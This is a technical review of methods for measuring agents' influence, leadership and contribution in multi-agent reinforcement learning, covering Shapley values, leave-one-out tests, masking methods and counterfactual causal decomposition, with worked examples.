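In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) tried to identify helpful actions without using rewards. *Empowerment* usually means how much an agent can affect its own future, so having more options counts as better. They argue that it can be more useful for a teammate to be certain about what to do than to have more options. In their introductory example, one player steps on a key that opens a gate for the other.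 The second player now has more routes, but its policy becomes more certain because one route is clearly best.

Their method works as follows:

1. Take a time step in which all the agents acted at once, and replay their actions one at a time in a random order.
2. Before and after agent $i$'s action, query the policies of the agents whose turn has not come yet.
3. Calculate how certain each of those policies is,

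$$\text{certainty}_j=\log|\mathcal{A}^j|-H(A^j),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}^j|$ is the number of actions available to agent $j$ and $H(A^j)$ is the entropy of its choice.

4. Credit $i$ with the total change in certainty, and average over time steps and orders.

If a teammate goes from an even choice between two actions to an 80–20 preference, its certainty rises by 0.28 bits. An action that leaves teammates less certain gets a negative score. A change from 80–20 to 20–80 scores zero, even though the teammate now prefers the other action. The researchers therefore add a second score, *consensus*, which compares what two agents' policies would do in each other's positions.

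They checked the scores against the agents' value functions, which estimate future reward:

| Environment | Episodes | Does certainty agree with estimated value? |
|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging: agents must surround one apple and pick it up together | 500 | Yes |
| Tag: predators chase prey | 500 | For the effects of prey on each other, but not for the effects of predators |
| Google Research Football | 50 | Only loosely |

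In the foraging game, after one agent moved to the cell below an apple, its teammates became more certain about where to go, and every agent's estimated value rose. This makes sense in a game with one meeting point.

In Tag, predators did better when they kept a range of actions open. When they approached the prey, it became more certain and its estimated value fell, presumably because fleeing was its only sensible option. So a rise in certainty can mean an agent has received help or is in trouble. To tell which, an analyst needs to know something about the game, which weakens the claim that policies alone are enough. Selmonaj and colleagues recommend using such knowledge to interpret the scores.

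In football, just before a goal, teammates increased the certainty of the player with the ball and opponents reduced it. Averaged over 50 episodes, no other player had a noticeable effect on that player's certainty or value. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the player copes well with disturbance, but helpful and harmful effects may also have cancelled out, which they acknowledge can happen with these averages.

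The replay also passes through artificial situations in which some agents have moved and others haven't. In a game where everyone moves at once, the policies may never have encountered such situations in training, so their outputs may not mean much.

### Effects that involve three agents or take time

Influence scores usually compare two agents at a time. Suppose two agents each signal with probability one half, and a third agent responds according to a fixed rule. The table gives the first agent's influence on the third at a moment when both signal:

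| The third agent moves if | First agent's influence, averaging over the second | First agent's influence, holding the second fixed | Influence of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one signals | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| At least one signals | 0.42 bits | 0 bits | 0.42 bits |

Under the first rule, one signal reveals nothing unless the other is known, as with the synergy between the random drones. Under the second, either signal is enough, so removing just one changes nothing. However the analyst treats the second agent, the first will appear to have no influence under one of the two rules. The analyst can detect the influence in both cases by changing both signals together, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group.

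Scores that cover only one step also miss delayed effects. A cleaner in Cleanup may have no immediate effect on an eater, but its work can give the eater apples to pick twenty steps later. *MAGIC* predicts two futures that differ only in one agent's action, then adds up the differences in what happens to that agent's teammates over several steps. Its predictions come from a learned model, so errors can build up. An analyst with the real simulator could avoid this by running both futures. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a running record of which parts of the environment agents have affected, such as the position of a box, and gives more weight to influence that continues over time.

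Influence measured over a longer period is harder to interpret. Moving one greedy pursuer changes where the evader runs, and the other pursuers follow the evader. Over several steps, pursuers would therefore influence each other even if they ignored each other completely.

### Finding a leader

A leader is an agent whose choices determine where the group goes or what it works on. An agent can have high influence without being a leader, as when an evader influences every pursuer or a robot stuck in a doorway influences every agent behind it. A leader can also have a low influence score. If only one agent follows the leader directly and all the others follow that agent, a one-step score will rank the second agent higher.

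Leadership is easier to test when only one agent has the relevant information. In *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the followers receive no information about the goal, which is placed at random each episode. If they reach it reliably, they must get the information from the leader, either directly or through other followers. An analyst could confirm this by giving the leader a different goal and checking whether the whole group goes there.

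An outsider may not know which agent has the information. In *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies*, Bachoumas and Artemiadis (2025) trained a robot to find a swarm's leader by moving among its members and disturbing them. The swarm's members follow programmed flocking rules and do not learn. One of them, the leader, heads for a goal and attracts all the others at any distance. The robot pushes away any member it gets close to, with the same push for leader and followers.

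The prober can observe the members' positions and movements, but doesn't know the flocking rules. During training, its main reward was approximately

$$r=N Q_L-1$$

where $N$ is the size of the swarm and $Q_L$ is the leader's share of the prober's close contacts. Spreading its contacts evenly earns nothing, and staying with the leader earns up to $N-1$. To name a leader, a separate program starts with equal probabilities for all members and updates them from the contact counts, using earlier simulations in which the leader was known.

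Bachoumas and Artemiadis trained the prober on swarms of 15 and tested it on 1,000 simulated cases with swarms of 19. It identified the leader in 75.8% of them, and in 70.7% when the swarm also moved faster than in training. Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time. When the prober was wrong, its confidence was often low. It also earned high rewards in swarms of 6 to 19, although the paper gives identification rates only for 19.

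The same policy worked without further training on a swarm of seven real robots. In one run, the prober lost sight of two followers after 131 seconds, and the probability it assigned to the true leader fell from 93% to 40.7%, then recovered. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't give a success rate for real robots.

The prober clearly finds leaders in this kind of swarm, but the experiments don't show that it succeeds because it disturbs the swarm. Its final answer depends on which member it stayed close to, not on a measurement of how the others reacted. It might have identified the leader only from how the leader moved. Bachoumas and Artemiadis compared several network designs for the prober, all of which could interact with the swarm, but didn't compare them with one that only watches.

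Applying this to a trained team would be harder because training the prober requires knowing the true leader, which is what an analyst would be trying to find. With access to a simulator, the analyst could push each agent in turn by the same amount and measure how far the rest of the group changes course.

A trained group may also have no leader, but the prober's program can't report this because it always divides its probability among the members. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), language-model agents without assigned roles worked on shared problems through a forum. Of 707 runs, 149 contained at least eight instructions to a named teammate. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of those 149.

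In one of the five, a team of five agents searched for the source of groundwater contamination. One agent divided up the work, settled disputes and wrote 31 of the 56 instructions. The team's best score rose from 60.3 when this agent took charge to 67.9 when it last posted, and then to 73.05 by the end. The run placed fourth among ten with teams of that size.

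## Removing agents to measure their contribution

An agent can strongly influence its teammates without improving the team's result. To measure how much an agent adds to the reward, researchers run the trained team without it and compare the results. Teammates may cover for the missing agent, which complicates the comparison. In most simulators, the agent's body also stays in the environment, so researchers must decide what it does.

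### Leave-one-out tests and the Shapley value

A *leave-one-out* test removes one agent and keeps the rest. Let $N$ be the full team and $v(S)$ the average reward when only the agents in the group $S$ take part. Agent $i$'s score is then

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Suppose a team consists of a carrier, C, and two interchangeable scouts, A and B. The team receives a reward of 12 if C and at least one scout are present, and 0 otherwise. Removing A leaves the reward at 12 because B does the same job, so A scores 0, and so does B. Removing C reduces the reward to 0, so C scores 12. An analyst who concluded from these scores that the scouts contribute nothing might remove both, which would also reduce the reward to 0.

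Each score is correct, but it only describes what happens when one agent leaves. The Cleanup group with three cleaners could have the same problem. If any two could keep the river clean, every cleaner would score 0.

The *Shapley value* also considers smaller groups. It imagines assembling the team one agent at a time, records how much the reward rises when each agent joins, and averages over all possible orders. For the scouts and the carrier there are six orders:

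| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** | **8** |

The scouts now get some credit, because each is useful when the other is absent. For $n$ agents, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big),$$

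where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ join before $i$.

The Shapley value is the only division with all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the full team's reward minus the reward with nobody present.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- **Null player:** an agent that never adds anything gets 0.
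- **Additivity:** if the reward is the sum of two parts, such as apples and deliveries, an agent's value for the total is the sum of its values for the parts.

Leave-one-out scores do not always add up to the team's reward. If two agents earn 12 together and nothing when either is removed, each agent scores 12, and the scores add up to 24.

The main drawback of the Shapley value is the amount of computation it takes. Leave-one-out needs results for $n+1$ groups, but the Shapley value needs them for all $2^n$, which is 32 groups for five agents and more than a million for twenty. Each group also has to play many episodes because results vary by chance.

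### What the absent agent does

In the example, a missing scout does nothing. Suppose the analyst instead replaces each missing scout with an agent that moves at random and gets in the way, which lowers the team's score by 3. A missing carrier still does nothing.

| Agents present | Missing scouts do nothing | Missing scouts move at random |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | 12 |
| C and one scout | 12 | 9 |
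| C only | 0 | −6 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| One scout only | 0 | −3 |
| Nobody | 0 | −6 |

Each scout now saves the team 3 whenever it joins, on top of anything else it adds. The policies are unchanged, but the Shapley values become 5, 5 and 8, and the leave-one-out scores become 3, 3 and 12. The Shapley values now add up to 18 because the baseline group loses 6 instead of earning nothing.

An agent's contribution is therefore always relative to a substitute. "Scout A contributes 5" means that A is better than a random mover by 5 on average, and the claim is incomplete without the exclusion rule.

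### Predators and apple pickers

*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) tested Shapley values on trained teams. To estimate an agent's Shapley value, the program picks a random group of its teammates, plays one episode with the agent and one without it, and records the difference in reward. It repeats this $M$ times and averages the differences. The paper tried three rules for what a missing agent does: nothing, take random actions, or copy the action of a randomly chosen agent that is present.

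The first environment was predator-prey, with three predators chasing one faster prey. Heuillet and colleagues trained five separate teams. Although the predators were equally fast, some caught the prey more often than others, and their Shapley values followed the same order as their catch counts. The researchers then gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, against 1.3 for the prey. The fastest predator had the highest Shapley value, and the slowest had a value near zero.

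This is reassuring, but catches are an imperfect standard. A predator that drives the prey towards a teammate contributes without catching anything, so a good measure should sometimes differ from the catch count.

With 1,000 samples, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average when speeds were equal. With unequal speeds, the difference was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest. The slowest predator's exact value is near zero, so even a small error is a large percentage of it. Sampling saves little in a team of three. It took 6,000 episodes, while playing 1,000 episodes with each of the eight possible groups takes 8,000. Both the saving and the difficulty of checking the estimates grow quickly with team size.

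The second environment, Harvest, had six agents. Five had similar values, and the sixth had a value near zero. In recordings, the sixth agent wandered around without picking apples and sometimes ran into the edge of the map. Heuillet and colleagues then deleted it from the map. Total reward stayed near 450, and the other agents' values hardly changed.

Deleting the agent is a good check because it doesn't depend on any substitute for it. It confirms that this agent was unnecessary, but some of the other five may have been unnecessary too. Apples in Harvest grow back at a limited rate, so four agents might have collected nearly as many as five. The paper also treats the five agents' similar values as evidence that they were cooperating, but agents that each picked apples in their own corner and ignored the others could also have similar values.

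The Shapley values also helped explain changes during training. When the agents' rewards became less equal at one point, the values showed that one agent was contributing less than the others. The individual rewards in Harvest would also have shown this, but Shapley values need only the team's total reward, so they could identify such an agent in a game with a single shared reward.

The calculations were slow. With five agents, 1,000 samples took about ten hours on a six-core desktop processor.

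### Why random substitutes lowered the values

The choice of exclusion rule made a large difference in Harvest. Values averaged 73.1 points higher under the "do nothing" rule than under the "copy another agent" rule, while the copying and random rules differed by only 20.5 points. For comparison, five agents sharing a reward of 450 equally would get 90 points each.

Heuillet and colleagues explain that random movers do damage, such as stripping an apple tree so that it never grows back, which lowers the reward of most groups and therefore the values. In the scout example, however, harmful substitutes raised the values. The effect depends on whether putting the trained agent back undoes the harm. Putting a scout back always removes one random mover and prevents a loss of 3 points. In Harvest, other random movers may already have ruined the orchard, so one more trained picker has few apples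 left to pick and adds little.

If the values are exact, damage to partly complete teams can move credit from one agent to another, but it can't lower the average value. Exact values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward of a group made up entirely of substitutes. The full team earns the same under every substitution rule, so the average can fall only if the substitutes earn more by themselves. That is plausible for random movers in Harvest, which will pick some apples by accident, while motionless agents pick none.

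The published values are estimates, however, and the sampling may matter. If the program picks every group of teammates equally often, it estimates a different quantity, the *Banzhaf value*, which gives every group the same weight:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

Banzhaf values have no fixed total, so damage to partly complete teams could lower all of them at once.

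Heuillet and colleagues recommend the "do nothing" rule as the most faithful. It is closest to what people usually mean by absence, but a motionless agent can still block a doorway, and some agents, such as a drone that falls when its motors stop, have no neutral action.

The same issue affects groups of language models. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to change one agent in teams that were prompted but not trained together. In teams with a coordinator, removing agents assigned most of the importance to a few of them, since a team without its coordinator may not function at all. Keeping every role but giving one agent a different underlying model spread importance much more evenly. For centrally coordinated teams on a planning task set in Minecraft, evenness rose from 0.58 with removal to 0.93 with model replacement, where 1 is a perfectly equal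 spread.

They also tested a shortcut in which a language model reads about the team and predicts how the team would do without a given agent. On the same task, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the real team failed. More capable models did not consistently make better predictions.

### Cheaper estimates

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, reduce the cost by applying leave-one-out to single time steps. At each step, the program copies the environment once per agent. In agent $i$'s copy, that agent does nothing and the others act as usual. Its importance is the average difference in immediate reward:

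$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r^t-r^t_{-i}\big)$$

where $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $r^t_{-i}$ is the reward in the copy. The cost grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the agents stay in situations that the full team really reached.

The scores correlated strongly with Shapley values in a foraging game and a warehouse game. Both games give a reward as soon as an agent collects food or delivers a shelf. The method would do badly in Cleanup, where cleaning leads to reward only later, because a cleaner's score would be close to zero however much the team relied on it.

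Mahjoub and colleagues used the scores to investigate known differences between training methods. Teams whose members had separate networks earned less reward than teams with parameter sharing, and their members contributed less evenly. This unevenness is a useful clue about where training goes wrong, but the comparison doesn't establish that it caused the lower reward.

Ordinary leave-one-out is often good enough for ranking agents. Lu and colleagues found that its rankings agreed fairly well with Shapley rankings, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, and took between a half and a twelfth of the computation. The correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role. Like the scouts, these two agents could replace each other, and leave-one-out gave most agents on the team scores near zero.

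An analyst who doesn't know whether the team has redundant members may therefore need the more computationally demanding method. One compromise is to remove agents in pairs as well as singly. This requires evaluating only $n(n-1)/2$ more groups, or 190 for a team of twenty, and it would show that the team needs at least one scout. It would still miss redundancy among three interchangeable agents.

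Training methods face the same computational burden. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language models. It starts from the Shapley formula but credits each agent with the drop in accuracy when that agent is masked out. This is a leave-one-out measure, so it may undervalue redundant agents.

Other researchers train a model to predict the values of groups they haven't tested. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) did this for the parts of molecules, using *Myerson values*, a variant of Shapley values in which members with no connection to one another count as separate groups. On the three molecules small enough for an exact check, its results were close to the exact values and took less than a second, while the exact calculation took up to 169 seconds. Similar speedups might be possible for agents, but gathering the training data would take longer because measuring how well a group of agents performs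 requires many episodes rather than one quick calculation.

### Learning which agents can act at random

The scores so far average over whole episodes or over all time steps, but an agent's importance can change from moment to moment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, developed a method called EMAI that scores every agent at every step. It works as follows:

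1. Freeze the trained team and measure its average reward, $J(\pi)$, over 500 episodes.
2. Give each agent a *masking agent*, which decides at every step whether to let the original action through or replace it with a random one.
3. Train the masking agents together so that the reward with masking, $J(\pi^\theta)$, stays as close as possible to the original:

$$\min_\theta\,\big|J(\pi)-J(\pi^\theta)\big|$$

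4. Add a small bonus for every action they replace. Without it, they could succeed by never replacing anything.
5. Treat an agent as important at a given moment if its masking agent is unlikely to replace its action.

Training the masking agents together lets them account for combinations and delayed effects. The method needs only the original agents' observations and actions and an environment to run them in, not access to their networks.

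EMAI was compared with three other methods on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. At each step, the agent that each method rated most important had its action replaced with a random one, and the change in reward was measured relative to the change from disturbing a randomly chosen agent. The agents EMAI picked produced the largest relative change in all seven tasks, by margins of 11% to 118%. In the largest battle, with 27 units, the other methods were hardly better than picking an agent at random, and sometimes worse.

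This test favours EMAI somewhat, because it uses the same kind of disturbance that EMAI learned from. Two further tests used different changes:

| Task | Change in reward when noise disrupts the chosen agent: EMAI | Other methods | Change in reward after correcting the chosen agent: EMAI | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, eight marines | −1.43 | −0.41 to −0.53 | +0.92 | +0.26 to +0.71 |
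| Football, counter-attack | −4.45 | −3.16 to −3.45 | +1.44 | −0.63 to +0.07 |

The noise affected the agent's observations. The corrections replaced its action with one recorded in a similar situation during a high-scoring episode. EMAI had the best average in all seven tasks on both tests, which is good evidence that it finds agents whose actions matter. In two tasks, though, the gain from corrections was smaller than its standard deviation.

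The scores can also help people follow a team's strategy. In the 27-unit battle, EMAI picked out units on the flanks that spread out to half-surround the enemy, which would be hard to notice from counts of hits. In the football counter-attack, it picked out the player running with the ball, then the one who received and passed it, and finally the scorer. The researchers also showed 36 people replays with the important agents marked. Three quarters thought EMAI's choices matched their intuition better, and 58% thought they helped reveal flaws in the strategy. The study recorded these opinions but didn't test whether the marks helped anyone predict what the team would do.

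EMAI doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. Suppose a scout acting randomly does no harm in the carrier example. The masking agents then earn the largest bonus without losing reward by replacing one scout's actions and leaving the other scout alone. Replacing either scout works equally well, so EMAI could label A essential and B useless in one training run and the reverse in another. Shapley values avoid this because of their symmetry property.

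*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025), a later method with a similar design, has agents share information about which states they have already tested with random actions. It learns the masks while the agents are training, so an analyst couldn't use it in this form on a finished team.

### Scoring pairs of agents

A single number per agent can't show that A and B are substitutes or that each of them works with C. An *interaction index* scores pairs. It starts from how much more agent $i$ adds to a group $S$ when agent $j$ is present than when $j$ is absent:

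$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=\big(v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big)-\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

The *Shapley interaction index* averages this over all groups that contain neither agent:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

In the example, A and B have no joint effect when C is absent. When C is present, $\Delta_{AB}$ is $(12-12)-(12-0)=-12$. The average is −6, and the negative sign means the scouts are redundant. Each scout scores +6 with C, because a scout and a carrier achieve together what neither can alone. These scores stay the same when random movers replace the missing scouts, because the loss of 3 per mover cancels out. Substitutes that interfere with one another would change the scores.

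The joint effects also explain the Shapley values. The Shapley value divides each group's joint effect equally among its members, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes for the inputs of a prediction model. Here A and C have a joint effect of 12, and so do B and C. These add up to 24, but the total is 12, so the joint effect of all three agents is −12. Scout A gets half of its joint effect with C and a third of the three-agent effect, which is $6-4=2$. C gets half of each pair's effect and a third of the three-agent effect, which is $6+6-4=8$.

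In *Det-MASO*, Wu and Yang (2026) trained five neural networks together to forecast share prices, then calculated exact interaction scores for them. Five networks form only 32 possible groups, and the system combines their forecasts by a weighted average, so one can be left out by adjusting the weights. The strongest positive interactions were between networks specialised in rising markets and networks specialised in falling ones. This is supervised forecasting rather than reinforcement learning, and the networks don't act in a shared environment, so the system adjusts to a missing member more easily than a team of robots would.

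Some pair scores have the opposite sign. Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, defines the synergy of two agents as

$$\sigma_{ij}=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i,j\})-\phi_i-\phi_j,$$

where $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are leave-one-out scores, and reads a positive result as cooperation. For the two scouts, this gives $12-0-0-0=12$, so a pair of interchangeable agents would count as cooperating. Two agents that earn 12 only when both are present would score $12-0-12-12=-12$ and count as interfering with each other. Substituting the definitions shows that $\sigma_{ij}$ is exactly $-\Delta_{ij}(N\setminus\{i,j\})$, so an analyst can correct it by reversing the sign. Weinberg's experiments used programmed agents that mostly made greedy choices, and so they don't test the method on learned coordination.

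Pair scores can also reduce the computation needed for Shapley values. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) assumes that interactions above a chosen size are zero, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. If that size is two, the assumption fails for the scouts and the carrier, whose three-way effect is −12. It may also fail in many trained teams, since a task that needs any two of five agents has effects that involve more than two.

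### Objections to these scores

Removing agents can put the rest in situations they never encountered during training. A scout that has always worked with a carrier may behave erratically when left alone, and its results are then poor evidence of what it normally does. Shapley values are especially prone to this problem because they give a lot of weight to small teams. With five agents, one fifth of the weight in an agent's value goes to what it achieves alone and another fifth to what it adds to a single teammate.

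Leave-one-out reduces the problem of unfamiliar situations by keeping the rest of the team together, and EMAI and Mahjoub and colleagues' method reduce it further by changing single actions. An analyst who calculates Shapley values can also check how much of each value comes from very small groups. Retraining the team without the agent would remove the unfamiliar situations, but it would show whether the others could have learned to manage without the agent, rather than whether the current team relies on it, which is what the original tests show.

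Averages also hide roles. A cleaner and an apple-eater could have the same Shapley value despite doing different jobs. Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that their values can't explain a particular episode or action. Selmonaj and colleagues' certainty scores do credit individual actions, using a similar average over orders but no reward. Defenders of contribution scores usually say that the scores are only meant to rank agents, and that an analyst should combine them with recordings or clusters that show what the agents do. This is reasonable as long as nobody reads a high score as a description of the agent's part in the strategy.

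The objection with the least satisfactory answer is that redundancy leaves no single correct way to divide the reward:

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Banzhaf value | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Shapley value with random movers | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |

Another argument for the first row comes from game theory. A division is in the *core* if no group could earn more by itself than its members receive. The Shapley value is outside the core here because it gives A and C a total of 10, and they could earn 12 without B. The only division in the core is 0, 0 and 12 for A, B and C. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) notes that the Shapley value is always in the core for "convex" games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group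 as to a smaller one within it. Redundancy breaks that condition, because a scout adds 12 when it joins C alone and nothing when the other scout is already present.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that the core has little relevance because trained agents can't leave to form their own team, and that the four properties single out one division. But the properties still need justification. Symmetry and the null-player property seem natural for an explanation, but it is less clear why the values should add up to the total. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the properties to design training methods, allows designers to drop the part of a method that enforces a property if that property doesn't suit the task.

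Which score is more useful depends on the decision it will inform. Leave-one-out with a real removal directly tests which single agent a team can do without. If several agents may fail at once, Shapley or Banzhaf values are more informative because they include teams with several agents missing. An agent's measured contribution also depends on how success is defined. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues examined, replacing the "Specialist" agent's underlying model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but improved the team's medical ethics score more than any other replacement did.

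## Explaining single episodes with counterfactuals

Average contribution scores don't explain why a particular episode went wrong. Suppose a drone sprays water on a fire, but the building burns down anyway. An investigator may want to know whether foam would have saved the building. This is a counterfactual question because it is about what would have happened in this same fire, including whatever bad luck affected it.

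Running the simulator again with foam doesn't show whether foam would have put out this particular fire. Suppose water puts out 50% of such fires and foam puts out 60%. Foam would then succeed in 60% of new runs, but those runs would include many easy fires, and this fire probably wasn't easy, since water failed to put it out.

A *structural causal model* deals with this by separating chance from everything else. Each variable follows from earlier variables and a noise term by a fixed rule:

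$$S_t=f(S_{t-1},\mathbf{A}_{t-1},U_t),\qquad A_{i,t}=g_i(S_t,V_{i,t})$$

Here $S_t$ is the state, $A_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s action, and $U_t$ and $V_{i,t}$ are the noise in the environment and in the agent's choice. Once the noise is known, nothing else is random. In the fire example, let the noise be the strength of the wind, from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Water works if the wind is below 0.5, and foam works if it is below 0.6. The analysis then has three steps:

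1. **Infer the noise.** Water failed, so the wind was between 0.5 and 1.
2. **Change the action.** Replace water with foam, whatever the drone's policy would have chosen.
3. **Replay.** Keep the inferred noise and let everything else follow from the rules, including the other agents' later actions. Foam works only if the wind was between 0.5 and 0.6, which has a probability of 20%.

Foam would therefore have had a 20% chance of saving this building, not 60%. The replay continues to the end of the episode, unlike the one-step influence measure. It also changes only one decision, whereas Weinberg replaces all of an agent's actions with those of a baseline policy and averages several replays.

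### Splitting an action's effect

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies a clinician and an AI assistant treating a simulated patient with sepsis. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician can override it. In one failed episode, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. The replay gave an 82% chance of success if the clinician had instead used vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The *total counterfactual effect* of the change is therefore 0.82.

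The new treatment would change the patient's condition directly and also change what the clinician and the AI did afterwards. To separate these effects, the researchers used a hybrid replay in which the patient gets the original treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have after the new one.

| Replay | Treatment at step 10 | Later actions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
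| Recorded episode | Original | As recorded | 0 |
| Hybrid | Original | As after the new treatment | 0.374 |
| Full change | New | As after the new treatment | 0.82 |

The part that passes through the agents is 0.374, and the remaining 0.446 passes through the environment.

This split always adds up, but it isn't the only one possible. An analyst could instead start with the new treatment and the recorded later actions, then change those actions. Suppose a drug works only if the doctors also adjust the follow-up care, and adjusting the care alone does nothing. The published method would then attribute the whole effect to the environment, and the reverse order would attribute it all to the agents. The 0.374 and 0.446 therefore depend partly on the order.

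The method then uses Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the effect between them. For each group of agents, it replaces the members' later actions with the changed ones and keeps everyone else's as recorded. In the sepsis episode, the AI's later responses account for about 26% of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19%.

It also divides the environment's part among the later states, according to how much knowing the noise at each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect. Nearly all of the environment's part went to step 13. This helps find the moments when chance mattered, but a state with no randomness gets no credit even if the whole effect passes through it.

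In a larger test on 600 failed episodes, the researchers found 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. They measured the effect through the AI alone, through the clinician alone and through both together. The two separate effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%. This can happen if, for example, a better recommendation from the AI helps only when the clinician also stops overriding it.

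The Shapley values add up to the joint effect by definition, so their sum can't test whether the effect was divided correctly. A better test is that the clinician's share fell as the researchers made the clinician trust the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI.

### A planner and two trained actors

The second test used agents trained by reinforcement learning. Two actors collect and deliver coloured objects in a grid world, following instructions from a language model planner. Some coloured cells impose random penalties, which are much smaller if the actor is carrying an object of the same colour as the cell.

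In the recorded episode, both actors delivered pink objects and the total reward was 183.2. The researchers then made the second actor pick up a green object instead. The planner sent that actor to the green delivery point, and the total reward in the printed replay was 199.0.

The two parts of this effect have opposite signs. In the hybrid replay, the actor follows the green route but receives the penalties for carrying a pink object. It therefore loses 30 to 50 points on each green cell instead of 5 to 15, which makes the agents' part negative. The environment's part is positive because it includes the benefit of carrying the matching object. An analyst looking only at the agents' part might wrongly conclude that the actor's new route was a mistake.

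The method assigned the agents' part entirely to the second actor. The first actor got zero because it didn't react to the change. The planner also got zero, although it had issued the new instruction, because it can't affect the environment directly. The replay sets the actor's movements without needing the instruction that produced them. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean the planner was unnecessary. The same problem could arise in any team where some agents only give orders.

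The researchers instead changed the planner's earlier instruction so that the planner told the second actor to take the green object. The total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the agents rather than through the environment.

### Outcomes with several causes

An action is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, no single vote is a but-for cause, because the candidate would still have won by 10 to 1 if one voter had switched. The outcome is *overdetermined*, meaning it has more support than it needs.

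Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle this by allowing other changes first. Roughly, an action is an *actual cause* if the outcome would depend on it after some such changes. Its *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes required. In a vote won by 6 to 5, each of the winner's votes is already decisive, so $N=0$ and each has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

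In the earlier example of two interchangeable scouts and a carrier, each scout would have a degree of 1/2 for a successful episode and the carrier would have 1. These degrees measure how close each agent came to being decisive. Unlike Shapley values, they aren't shares of the result, since they add up to 2.

The result also depends on which events the model includes. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If the model records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's has 0. If it records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws are causes. An analyst who knew that two drones had sprayed a fire, but not whose water had put it out, would have the same difficulty.

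An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on which changes are possible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers a voter with 1,000 votes and another with one, both supporting the winner. If the first voter could split the 1,000 votes evenly, the second voter's vote could become decisive, so the second voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the first voter must cast them as a block, the single vote can never be decisive.

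### Agents that react to what they observe

Agents in an episode usually act in sequence and respond to what they have seen. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows how this creates problems for the usual definitions of actual causality.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Preventing the first poisoning wouldn't save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore a pair of actions: the first poisoning and the assassin's decision *not* to poison the water the second time.

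The paper avoids this by using each agent's *information state*, whatever the agent bases its decision on at that moment. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the changed episode. In the changed episode, the assassin would have found clean water at the second chance, so its action there becomes a background condition and only the first poisoning is a cause.

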